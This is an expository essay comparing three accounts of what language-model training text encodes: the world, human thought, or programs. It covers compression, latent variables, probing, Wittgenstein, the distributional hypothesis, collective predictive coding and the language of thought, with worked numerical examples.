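# What text encodes: the world, human thought, or programs, and what each would mean for training language models

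## What a model trained on text is asked to learn

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next word is. It can write a paragraph or an essay by adding a likely word to the input and repeating the calculation. Its developers start with a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units whose connections carry adjustable numbers (the weights). They tune these weights on a vast body of writing instead of specifying the rules for continuing text by hand. Although the network has no direct contact with the objects and people described in that writing, the finished model answers questions about physics, geography, mathematics and human motives.

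There are at least three explanations for why text works so well as training material. On the world account, text compresses regularities of the non-linguistic world. For example, what people write reflects the fact that glass is brittle and rivers run downhill. On the thought account, text reflects the structure of the human thinking that produced it. On the program account, sentences specify operations, and a model learns to carry them out by learning to predict text. All three explanations concern the same training procedure, which is simple enough to state exactly.

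### Next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later stages train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The three accounts are mainly about pretraining, because most of what a model learns comes from that stage.

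The score that pretraining drives down is the loss. For a text of n tokens it is

loss = −(1/n) × [log₂ p(token 1) + log₂ p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log₂ p(token n | all earlier tokens)]

or, in words, the average of −log₂ p(next token). Take the text "The glass broke", and count each word as one token. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 1/4 as an opening word, gives "glass" 1/32 after "The", and gives "broke" 1/4 after "The glass". The three terms are 2, 5 and 2 bits, nine bits in all, and the loss is 3 bits per token. A second model that differs only in giving "broke" a probability of 1/2 pays 2, 5 and 1 bits, for a loss of about 2.67. A model that gave "broke" a probability of 1 would pay nothing for it, and one that gave it almost zero would pay heavily.

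This score is not defined in terms of truth, meaning or glass. The training objective determines what counts as success, but there may be many ways to succeed. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model merely predicts tokens and so cannot do anything more interesting. That argument treats the training objective as a full description of what the model does.

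### Prediction as compression

The loss is measured in bits because it is almost exactly the space needed to store the text using the model. The first model can store "The glass broke" in about nine bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, arithmetic coding. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "The" gets a quarter of the interval. It then divides that quarter among the possible second tokens, where "glass" gets 1/32, and divides again for "broke", which gets 1/4. The remaining interval has a width of 1/4 × 1/32 × 1/4 = 1/512, and it takes about nine binary digits to name a number inside it. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions, see which interval the number falls in at each step, and recover the text without error. With perfect arithmetic,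 the stored version is at most two bits longer than the total loss, however long the text is.

A better predictor gives the true text a wider interval, which takes fewer bits to specify, so a lower loss means a shorter encoding. With the second model, the same three words take about eight bits. The idea predates today's models; *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) credits Schmidhuber and Heil with coupling a small neural network to such a coder in 1996.

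Current models compress text very well. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) scored 80 models on how well they compressed newly published text, which was unlikely to be in their training data. The best model in the main results, Gemma-4-31B, compressed text to about 6% of its original size, averaged over 14 kinds of text. It compressed English fiction to 9.17% and C++ code to 3.16%, so fiction took up nearly three times as much space as code of the same original length.

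These figures leave out the size of the model. When Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia with Llama 2, a model of seven billion weights, the text shrank to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary program gzip. Once they counted the weights as part of the message, the figure for Llama 2 rose to 1,408.9%. The short code is possible only because the receiver already holds a great deal of information in the weights. The three accounts are rival descriptions of that information, and we cannot choose between them from the loss alone, because saving a bit lowers the loss equally whether the saving comes from grammar or physics.

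### The hidden causes of text

A latent variable is something that a text does not state but that helped to cause it, such as a fact, a belief or a procedure. A model can lower its loss by inferring one. For example, a story might say that a glass has just fallen without mentioning the floor. The next word might be "broke" with probability 0.8 if the floor is stone and 0.1 if it is carpet. A model that treats the two floors as equally likely gives "broke" a probability of 0.45, so its loss is 1.15 bits if that word comes next. If footsteps echoed in the room a page earlier, a model that uses this clue might put the probability of stone at 90%. It then gives "broke" a probability of 0.73, and its loss on the word is 0.45 bits. Inferring the unstated floor type has reduced the loss by 0.7 bits.

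Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give the general form. If hidden concepts c generate both the context and the next token, then

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | c) × p(c | context), summed over all values of c.

If hidden concepts generate a text and the text determines them almost completely, the internal states of a model that predicts perfectly provably approximate a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts. Near-complete determination is a strong assumption about real text. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) also proves that some next-token predictors get every next-token probability right even though the input to their final layer lacks the information needed to predict the rest of the sequence. The loss rewards inferring hidden causes, but it does not guarantee that a model infers all of them or stores them in any one place.

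Which hidden causes are there to find? For most writing they form a chain:

world → mind → text

Someone perceives an event or hears about it, then writes about it. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin describes language as a "partial, noisy channel for human knowledge and thought" and identifies two losses before training begins: people write down only part of what they know and think, and only part of what they write ends up in the training data.

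A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, puts a limit on any such chain. Write I(X; Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

I(world; text) ≤ I(world; mind).

Text cannot carry more information about the world than its writers had. Suppose a glass stands in one of eight equally likely places on a table, so specifying its position takes three bits. A witness who noticed only which quarter of the table it stood in has two of those bits, so her written statement can carry at most two. It carries one if she writes only that the glass was "on the left", and none if she writes about something unrelated.

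That example also shows that the inequality limits how much text can carry about the world but doesn't determine how much it does carry. "Mind" here has to mean all the writers together, so a library can hold far more about the world than any single person knows. The chain is also only roughly right, because some text is produced with no mind in between, as when a weather station prints its own readings.

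Adding the model as a fourth link gives I(world; model) ≤ I(world; text), provided the model learns from text alone. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) uses this inequality to argue that scaling cannot supply information that the training text never contained. The argument is sound, and it matters a good deal for a company's accounts, where a verbal summary drops most of the figures. It matters much less for falling glasses, which people have described many thousands of times. The paper also concedes that a user can put the original records into the model's input.

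Minds are hidden behind text as well, so the thought account faces a ceiling of its own. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, split the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning M that remains after one has read the utterance U:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U),

where C is the context. The first term on the right is ambiguity that remains even for a listener who was there. The second is what only the context could clear up, and no system that sees the utterance alone can get past it, however much text it has read. They tested this on about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that viewers can work out from the scene. The theory capped accuracy at roughly 93%. A crude rule, which reads the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", scored 85%, and the language models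 did little better. But the context that the experiment withheld includes the earlier conversation, which a model reading a whole script would have. The result is best read as a limit on isolated lines, and long documents supply part of their own context.

### One sentence, three lessons

Consider what a model could gain from predicting this sentence: "The glass slid off the tilted table and broke."

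On the world account, the model learns a regularity about glass and gravity. To give "broke" a high probability at the end of the sentence, it needs something that works like the knowledge that unsupported objects fall and that glass shatters when it lands. If "sponge" replaced "glass", the probability of "broke" should fall sharply. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) states the general idea as "learning from language is learning about our world", and *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes text as a compressed and indirect record of dynamic processes.

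On the thought account, the model learns how a writer conceives of an event. In a sentence about a glass sliding and breaking in a kitchen, the writer has divided one continuous motion into two events, made the glass the subject, mentioned the tilt because it explains the slide, and left out the floor because any reader would assume it. The glass may be invented, since the sentence could come from a novel. The thought account still applies, because a writer thinks about an invented glass just as they would a real one. A defender of the world account has to add that invented glasses mostly behave like real ones, which they do outside fantasy.

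On the program account, the model learns an operation. The sentence is an instruction to update a described scene by moving the glass off the table and marking it as broken. This update helps the model predict that if the text continues "She knelt to pick up the", the next word is likely to be "pieces". The operation also works on unfamiliar words. A reader who doesn't know what a blicket is can still learn from "the blicket slid off the table and broke" that it is no longer on the table and no longer whole.

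### Looking inside with a probe

Researchers cannot tell from the loss alone which of these a model has learned, so they look at its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Their most common tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a given quantity from those activations. The researcher runs the model on texts for which the quantity is known, such as whether the glass is broken, then fits the probe on some of them and checks its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations.

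In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a small language model write 400,000 short documents while he nudged its activations, at every token, in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every twenty tokens the active one changed to a neighbour. The text looked ordinary and never mentioned the directions. He then trained a new, smaller model on only this text. The new model picked up traces of the directions from the text, and a linear probe on it identified the active one 57.7% of the time. Chance is 12.5%, and an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up would manage 76.2%.

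However, high probe accuracy is easy to over-interpret, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews two reasons why. Probes can extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, and a powerful probe can memorise its answers. To account for memorisation, some researchers also run the probe on shuffled labels and compare the two accuracies. Jerpelea also ran controls, and a probe still beat chance on a model that had learned from text without any extra guidance.

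The more serious problem is that a successful probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied tiny models that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could detect how deeply nested each position was, but erasing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Cutting just the link from a closing bracket back to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while cutting a random link lowered it by about one point. However, further tests suggested that the depth signal helps to form the link between partners, so it may still play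 an indirect role.

Showing that a model uses information therefore requires changing or erasing that information and checking whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite a case where it did, in which Lasri and colleagues found that erasing whether a noun was singular or plural made a model worse at choosing the verb.

One model could pass such tests for all three kinds of latent variable, since the accounts can all be partly true. The world and thought accounts overlap almost by definition, because a writer's conception of a falling glass includes a good deal of physics, and a model that recovers the conception gets some of the physics too. A model that updates a described scene also does so more accurately if it has learned how glass behaves. The accounts differ over which latent variable explains the most, either of the fall in loss or of what the model can later do. A variable's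 shares of the two may differ widely. Spelling and grammar could account for most of the fall in loss and still explain very little of why a model can answer a question about a tilted table.

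## Text as a representation of the world

The view that text represents the world draws on two ideas much older than language models. One, from philosophy, is that a sentence can share the structure of a fact. The other, from linguistics, is that the words around a word tell us something about its meaning.

### Pictures and neighbours

Wittgenstein (1922), in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, argued that a sentence is a picture of a possible situation. Its words stand for things, and the arrangement of the words shows how the things are supposed to be arranged. Swapping the two nouns in "the glass is on the tray" pictures a different situation with the same parts. A sentence need not look like the situation it pictures. A musical score, the sound of the orchestra and the groove in a gramophone record look nothing like one another, but there are rules for getting from each to the others, so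 they share a structure. The theory also explains why people can understand sentences they have never seen before, since familiar words in a new arrangement picture a new situation.

Wittgenstein's picture theory explains how one sentence can represent one situation, but not why patterns across millions of sentences should represent anything. The theory looks promising for the world account, because if each true sentence shares the structure of a fact, a large library shares the structure of many facts. But Wittgenstein held that nobody can tell whether a picture is accurate without comparing it with reality, and a model trained only on text can compare sentences only with other sentences. He also thought that the most basic facts are independent, so that none follows from another, and he called belief in a causal link between them superstition. Next-token prediction relies on the regularities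 he set aside, such as the fact that dropped glasses usually break.

The distributional hypothesis holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, so a word's contexts are a guide to its meaning. For example, in some collection of text, "glass" might occur near "broke" 8 times, near "filled" 6 times and near "barked" never. The counts for "cup" might be 6, 8 and 0, and for "dog" 0, 0 and 10. Each word's counts define an arrow in three-dimensional space, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.96 for "glass" and "cup" and 0 for "glass" and "dog", so the counts are enough to group the two drinking vessels without a definition of either word.

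Computational linguists usually credit the distributional hypothesis to the American linguist Zellig Harris and his British contemporary J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". *What company do words keep?* (2022) points out that the two men held incompatible versions of it. Harris looked for patterns within language itself, whereas Firth's "company" also included the social situation in which people speak. The text used to train a language model contains a vast number of the patterns Harris studied, but it includes the social situation only where someone has written it down.

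A program can learn a surprising amount about a word's meaning from the words that appear near it. Word2vec, a program from 2013, uses these nearby words to learn a list of numbers for each word. Subtracting the numbers for "UK" from those for "London" and adding those for "France" gives roughly the numbers for "Paris". But this approach can be poor at telling opposites apart, because words like "hot" and "cold" both appear near "soup", "weather" and "tap". Language models also use word order and long stretches of context, so they have more information to learn from.

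### Three senses of "complete"

It is tempting to argue that language can describe anything, and that a model trained on enough language will therefore learn about everything. The argument runs together three different claims about completeness:

- *Expressible*: for any fact, there is a possible sentence that states it.
- *Stated*: the text that people have actually written states the fact.
- *Recoverable*: a learner could work the fact out from that text.

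Wittgenstein came close to claiming that every fact is expressible. He wrote that people can construct languages that can express every sense, and made an exception only for the logical form that sentences share with reality, which they can show but not describe. Even if he was right, the text we have may not state or reveal a given fact.

A room described by three independent facts (whether the glass is on the table, whether it is full, and whether the window is open) has eight possible states. The same language can express all three facts and their denials in every state, so knowing the language gives you no information about which state the room is in. You need three more bits to know that. Wittgenstein likewise wrote that a list of all the elementary propositions describes the world completely only if it also identifies which ones are true.

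Most facts that could be put into words are never written down. Nobody recorded where your glass stood at noon yesterday, for example, though a dozen words would have been enough. Other facts are left out because they are awkward to express in words. A commenter on the essay *The case for GPT understanding language, by way of understanding the world* gave the example of assembly instructions, which are easy to follow as a diagram but can be incomprehensible as prose. Someone could write out the coordinates of every screw, but people draw a diagram instead, so the information never enters the text.

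A fact can also be recoverable from text that never states it. If one writer records that Anna is older than Ben and another that Ben is older than Carl, a reader can conclude that Anna is older than Carl. When texts conflict, though, readers may be unable to recover a fact even if some of the texts state it. For example, half of the surviving letters about a quarrel might blame one brother and half the other, with nothing to show who was lying.

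The view that text represents the world requires that a learner can recover information about a large and useful part of the world from text, though not all of it. How much it can recover depends on the learner as well as the text.

### The argument from transitivity

Philosophy Bear (2022), a pseudonymous blogger, offered a short argument that a good deal of the world is recoverable. The essay dates from 2019, soon after the release of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Philosophy Bear had expected that a computer would need sight, hearing and other senses before it could handle questions that required common sense. Then a program scored 90% on the questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade science exam, and text seemed to be enough for more problems than almost anyone had supposed. The explanation offered was roughly this:

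1. Language models reality, because the patterns in what people write mirror the patterns in how things are.
2. A language model models language.
3. Modelling is transitive: if X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z.

So a language model models reality. A later writer, quoted in the republished essay, supports premise 1 by pointing out that "dogs are mammals" is more common in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals.

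An obvious problem with treating text as a representation of the world is that people write false sentences. Philosophy Bear admits in a footnote that strictly only true sentences mirror the world, but replies that most of what people say is at least approximately true. This reply is stronger than it looks, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 witnesses each have an independent 60% chance of being right about whether a glass broke, and the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If 60 write that it broke and 40 that it didn't, the odds that it broke are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. But if 99 of the witnesses copied the first, all 100 reports are only as informative as one, and the odds that they are right are 1.5 to 1. Much of what people write is copied, so popular errors can persist however much text there is.

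Wittgenstein gives a learner some reason to think that witnesses are right more often than wrong. He considered a community that always said the opposite of what was true, and concluded that its sentences would have changed their meaning and so would be true. Words get their meanings partly from being used correctly most of the time, so a language in which everyone was wrong about everything isn't really possible. But people can still be widely mistaken about a particular subject, such as the cause of stomach ulcers.

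Even a text with no false sentences would misrepresent the world, because how often people mention something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Philosophy Bear calls the match between language and the world an isomorphism, but also describes it as inexact. Strictly, an isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves every relation, so "correlation" would be a safer word, and a correlation is enough for prediction.

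A language model can model language well without predicting every word, as long as it gets the probabilities right. Similarly, a weather model that gives a 30% chance of rain is good if it rains on about 30% of such days. A commenter on *The case for GPT understanding language* objected that text isn't predictable in the way that an orbit is. As proof, the commenter broke off to mention drinking a Yuengling beer the day before and waiting for the laundry, which no model could have foreseen. The example does show that much of any text will always go unpredicted.

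The premise that modelling is transitive is false as it stands, because two models in a row can each be accurate about different things. Suppose a set of short reports vary in only two ways: whether the glass broke, and whether the writer used British or American spelling. Each difference is worth one bit, and the two are unrelated. A report then carries one bit about the glass, but a model that picks up only the spelling carries one bit about the report and none about the glass.

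The later essay adds the condition that each model be "sufficiently faithful". Information theory gives one way to make this exact. If the model learns about the world only through the text, then

I(world; model) ≥ I(world; text) − H(text | model),

where H(text | model) is the number of bits of the text that what the model has retained leaves uncertain. In the spelling example this gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is what happened. If the model had picked up both bits, nothing would have been left uncertain and it would have had to carry the bit about the glass.

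So transitivity is guaranteed only when the model misses less information in the text than the text carries about the world. No real model comes close, because so much of any text is about everyday matters such as beer and laundry. Real models may still learn about the world, since the inequality covers the worst case, in which everything the model misses is about the world. Once a model has learned the easy patterns in spelling and grammar, it can lower its loss further only by learning other patterns, and some of those depend on facts about the world. The argument from transitivity is best read as a reason to expect models to learn such facts, and that reason should get stronger as models get better at prediction.

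### Chess, and a learner with no idea of people

Philosophy Bear's favourite example is chess. The blogger Scott Alexander had reported on GPT-2 after it was trained on the written moves of chess games. The model had never seen a board, but the notation follows the board closely. In a game that opens 1. Nf3 d5 2. g3 Nf6 3. Bg2, White's bishop can go to g2 only because a pawn left that square on the previous move. The rules of chess thus serve as the notation's grammar, and to predict which moves can come next, a model needs some equivalent of knowing where the pieces are. Philosophy Bear left open whether GPT-2 could analyse positions or had only memorised openings.

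Chess is also an especially favourable case. The full list of moves fixes the position of every piece, recorded games contain almost no illegal moves, and players don't leave out moves that seem too obvious to record. Chess therefore has none of the difficulties with premise 1, all of which arise in ordinary writing. The example shows that a model could in principle learn a world from symbols alone, provided the symbols determine that world.

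Another objection is that the learner has no reason to think there is a world behind the symbols. *The case for GPT understanding language* compares a language model with an imaginary machine, VisionPredictor, that has learned to predict patches of colour. The essay argues that nobody would doubt that such a machine had worked out something like chairs and trees, so we shouldn't doubt the equivalent for words. A commenter replied that if something looks like a rock from both sides and from close up, the simplest explanation is a rock. But someone who received all of GPT's training text as meaningless marks, and had no idea that minds existed, would have no reason to suppose that people lived in a world and wrote things down. Some statistical process might be a simpler explanation.

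A model that doesn't represent people and objects might be simpler, but it would also predict worse. We can weigh the two by adding the bits needed to specify a model to the bits needed to encode the text with it. Suppose a model that represents people and objects takes a billion more bits to specify than one that doesn't, but saves a tenth of a bit per token. Its total is lower once the text exceeds ten billion tokens, and developers train large models on trillions. Training doesn't minimise this sum exactly, but the commenter's worry looks much weaker for that much text than for a single page.

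Text can reveal structure, meaning how things relate to one another, but structure doesn't always determine what words refer to. Imagine a mirror-image world whose inhabitants use "left" for what we call right and "right" for what we call left. Their books would match ours letter for letter, so a learner could not tell from any amount of text which world it came from. Philosophy Bear cites a striking example of what structure can reveal: researchers matched the words of one language to those of another without any translated texts, just by comparing how words cluster within each language. But this links text to text, and both languages belong to people who live on the same planet. It doesn't establish grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they stand for.

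### Leaving things out

The world account has so far treated text as a good enough copy of the world despite its gaps, but the philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks the gaps are an advantage. *Language and Thought* (Rothschild, 2024) starts from the observation that only AI systems trained extensively on natural language reason well across many subjects. Systems that play games or recognise faces may be superb at one task, but they lack that breadth. His explanation is that language makes general inference computationally tractable because it describes situations compactly and leaves out irrelevant details.

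Rothschild compares sending someone the message "your bicycle has been stolen" with showing them a 15-second video of the theft. The message has 28 characters, including spaces, and takes 224 bits at 8 bits per character. (Rothschild gives 192, which counts only the 24 letters.) The video, at 100 kilobytes per second, takes about 12 million bits, or more than 50,000 times as much. He adds that the same amount of data could hold all of *War and Peace*, but by his own estimate the novel takes up 3 megabytes, twice the size of the video, so it would fit only if compressed.

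None of these slips affects the argument. A more serious problem is that smaller files are not, in general, easier to predict. Anyone can predict the next frame in an hour of uncompressed video of a blank wall, though the file is enormous. A good password takes up only a few bytes and is unpredictable by design. Compressing a file further makes its next bit harder to guess, because compression removes whatever was predictable, until each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Rothschild concedes in a footnote that the difficulty of prediction depends on how probability is spread over the possibilities, rather than simply on how many there are.

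Irrelevant detail can also slow learning less than one might expect. Suppose a learner has to find the one bit in a file that determines whether the owner walks home, and that the bits otherwise behave like coin tosses. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so the learner needs about 8 examples for a file of 224 bits and about 24 for a file of 12 million. A file about 50,000 times as large therefore requires only about three times as many examples.

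The video is hard to interpret because the theft is a pattern spread across millions of pixels, none of which means "stolen" by itself. The pattern would look quite different with another thief, another lock or worse weather. The message states the theft in one word. A few pages after the bicycle example, Rothschild makes the better argument that to infer anything useful from a scene, a system must first sort it into the categories that matter and then reason with them. The writer of a text has already done much of that sorting.

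This also explains why compactness isn't enough. Chess notation is extremely compact, but it can only describe chess. Language is compact and can describe almost any subject, and Rothschild's explanation depends on both properties. He says the explanation would be wrong if a system trained without language learned to continue videos in a way that showed a good grasp of causes, agents and numbers. He wrote most of the chapter in 2024 and has since acknowledged that newer models trained on video would need discussion, though he doubts that they change the basic argument.

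If text is useful because people have already sorted the world into bicycles, owners and thefts, then some of the credit belongs to them, which is awkward for the world account. Rothschild thinks that language largely reflects the division into objects, agents and causes rather than creating it, and he points to animals and infants, who reason about all three without words. A defender of the world account can say that these categories are useful because the world contains separate objects that act on one another. That is plausible for bicycles but less so for thefts, which depend on human ideas about property.

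### A language that pools what people see

Each writer sees very little of the world, but the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi has proposed how a language could hold what a whole community has perceived. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Taniguchi's *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* (2024) extends this theory to groups. In his account, a community adjusts its shared words to help its members predict what they will sense, much as a brain adjusts its internal states to improve its own predictions. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of several people looking at one apple from different angles. Each gets a different view, but the shared word "apple" helps each of them predict what they will see and links their views to one another.

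In the mathematical version each person k has an observation xₖ and an internal representation zₖ, and everyone shares a message m. Leaving out actions, the model is

p(m, all z, all x) = p(m) × the product over people of p(zₖ | m) × p(xₖ | zₖ).

Finding the best word means inferring m from everybody's z. The difficulty is that nobody can look into anyone else's head, so nobody has all the z's. Taniguchi's answer is a game in which two players name objects that both can see:

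1. Each player looks at the object and forms an internal representation of it.
2. The speaker picks a name at random, favouring names that fit what the speaker perceived.
3. The listener compares how well this name and the listener's own current name fit what the listener perceived. If the new name fits at least as well, the listener adopts it. If it fits worse, the listener adopts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two fits.
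4. The listener updates what the names mean, and the players swap roles.

Say the listener currently calls the object a cup. Things called "cup" look like this one with probability 0.4, and things called "bowl" with probability 0.1. If the speaker says "bowl", the listener accepts the name a quarter of the time.

These rules are a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly, so in the long run the players choose names as though they had combined their evidence. If the speaker's view favours "cup" over "bowl" by 4 to 1 and the listener's separate view favours it by 3 to 1, the pooled odds are 12 to 1. The players end up using the names in that ratio, even though neither learns what the other saw. Hagiwara and colleagues also ran the game with simulated agents that had different senses,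 and found that information from one agent's sense helped another agent that lacked it to sort objects into categories.

Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues apply the idea to language models in *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025). In their view, human society acts as an encoder, turning what people perceive and do into language, and a language model acts as the decoder. They call existing text a "fossil record" of a society's attempts to make sense of the world. The model recovers how concepts relate to one another rather than anyone's particular experiences. This would explain why the arithmetic with "London" and "Paris" works. The hypothesis gives a reason for the patterns that Harris and Firth noticed, and a way that a library could come to hold more than any one writer knew.

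Strictly, though, language on this view encodes people's internal representations, the z's, and it encodes the world only because those representations help to predict it. Taniguchi and colleagues accept this and describe a language model's knowledge as "pseudo-objective", a summary of many subjective models. They also claim that the structure inside a language model must mirror the structure of the human representations, since language is the only link between the two. This is the transitivity premise again, and it has the same weakness, because a model can predict text well and still miss some of what the text encodes.

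There is little evidence for the hypothesis so far. In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, Okumura and colleagues had people play the game, and the acceptance rule predicted fairly well when they would adopt a partner's name. This supports the rule as a description of listeners in a small experiment. Taniguchi and colleagues say that direct evidence for the larger claim is limited, and that whether ordinary conversation carries out this kind of inference at all is an open question. The naming game also has two players looking at the same object and a fixed procedure for accepting names. Most of the writing that language models learn from is more like a report of a distant earthquake, whose readers haven't seen the event and have no observations of their own to check the report against.

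## Text as a record of human thought

If Taniguchi is right, words encode the world only through people's internal representations of it. On the thought account, text mainly records those representations. What a model could learn from text then depends on the form human thought takes, which philosophers debated long before language models existed.

### A language inside the head

The best-known answer is the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that people think in mentalese, an inner system of symbols with its own vocabulary and grammar. William of Ockham developed a version of it in the fourteenth century, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a mentalese word for whales and another for mammals, which combine into an inner sentence meaning that whales are mammals.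 A person believes this if they hold the inner sentence in a way that guides what they infer and do. On this view, thinking is a chain of such sentences, each causing the next, so someone who also believes that Moby Dick is a whale can form the inner sentence meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal.

Mentalese has a combinatorial syntax, meaning that complex symbols contain simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. The thought that the glass is full and the window is open contains the same symbol you would use to think only that the glass is full. This structure shows how a physical system could reason. A rule that reduces any sentence of the form "P and Q" to "P" never turns a true sentence into a false one, and a machine can apply it using only the shapes of the symbols, not their meanings.

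One argument for mentalese is that thought is productive. People can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter, and so on until they run out of memory or patience. A finite brain can't store an unlimited number of thoughts separately, but it can store a limited vocabulary and apply the same rules of combination repeatedly. A sceptic can reply that each person has only a finite number of thoughts, so the unlimited ability is an idealisation that needs no explanation.

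The argument from systematicity starts from the premise that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, so it doesn't depend on infinity. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book may be able to say one of these and not the other, because each phrase is a separate item to learn. Thought doesn't seem to work this way, and mentalese explains why, because the same three symbols are enough for both thoughts.

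Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used these arguments in 1988 against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They accepted that someone could build a systematic network, but objected that someone could just as easily build one that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John, so connectionism fails to explain why every human mind is systematic. One possible explanation is learning from language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) observe in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that language models are hardly systematic before training and become more so by learning from language.

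A defender of Fodor can answer that a network that has become systematic has developed its own mentalese. Some philosophers allow that the parts of an inner sentence could be spread across a pattern of activity, rather than placed side by side like printed words, as long as later steps can extract and use them. A neural network could then implement mentalese, and the success of neural networks would not be evidence against it.

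People may also think in more than one format. They probably use something like a map to find their way home, but the negation of a map is not a map, so a thought such as "if the bridge is closed, she didn't come this way" needs some other format. In their 2023 defence of the hypothesis, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum suggest that different mental operations may use several smaller languages of thought. Rothschild points out that they make no case for a single general one resembling English. Multiple formats make the hypothesis easier to believe but pose a problem for the thought account, because written sentences might translate one inner language well and the others badly.

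### Translation or medium

In one version of the thought account, people think first and then put the result into words; in the other, they do some of their thinking in the words themselves.

Fodor held the first view, mainly because of an argument about how children learn to talk. A child learning the word "cat" has to guess that it refers to cats, which requires already being able to represent cats. If that ability came from another language the child had learned, the same problem would arise for that language. Fodor concluded that nobody learns mentalese. He accepted that children need experience before they can think about carburettors, but held that the experience triggers the concept without the child learning it by testing guesses. Critics mostly reply that there are other ways to learn a concept.

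On this version, text is an abridged translation of mentalese. Rothschild quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that a thought contains far more information than anyone has time to say, so speakers put a fraction of it into words and rely on listeners to fill in the rest. "She hit the man with the glass" could translate two sentences of mentalese, one in which the glass is the weapon and one in which it belongs to the man. A model that predicts well has to infer which the writer meant, because broken glass on the floor is likely only if the glass was the weapon. At best, a model trained on enough text would reconstruct mentalese and the rules for turning it into English without ever being trained on mentalese directly.

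In the second version, natural language is a medium of thought. Darwin believed that a long train of thought needs words just as a long calculation needs figures or algebra. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that language lets people combine information from parts of the mind that otherwise don't share it. For example, one system might track where things are and another who owns them, and the phrase "the glass to the left of Anna's" combines information from both. Daniel Dennett went further and suggested that people have concepts only because they have language.

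The best evidence for this version comes from number. Infants and animals can tell two things from three, but research on how children learn to count suggests that people need a system of symbols to grasp exact numbers above three. Lupyan and colleagues cite evidence that people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities even if they live in a society that counts. This shows that words can let people have thoughts they would otherwise find very hard to have, though it falls far short of establishing Dennett's suggestion that all concepts depend on language.

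If language is a medium of thought, a model trained on text learns that medium directly, along with the concepts that earlier speakers built into the vocabulary. At least for the thinking that people do in words, it doesn't have to reconstruct hidden thoughts behind the text. When it learns to predict the next line of an argument, it is learning to take a step that a person might take in the same words. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, seems to support this view. Lupyan and colleagues compare it to inner speech and note that it improves performance on many tasks, though not all. But people also do long division better on paper, and a follower of Fodor would say that the paper just stores the results of steps taken in mentalese.

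### Inferring the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas made a more modest claim that doesn't depend on either version. He argued that when language models predict the next word, they sometimes make approximate, partial inferences about the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text and of other people it mentions.

Consider the popular belief that glass is a slow-flowing liquid, which people often use to explain why old window panes are thicker at the bottom. The belief is false. Suppose that 30% of people who write about old windows hold it, that 60% of the believers mention thick-bottomed panes, and that 10% of the others do. Once a writer has mentioned them, the probability that the writer is a believer is

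(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%.

If half of the believers go on to blame flowing glass and none of the others do, a model that makes this inference should raise the probability of that explanation from 15% to 36%. Knowing how glass behaves would not be enough for the model to make this adjustment.

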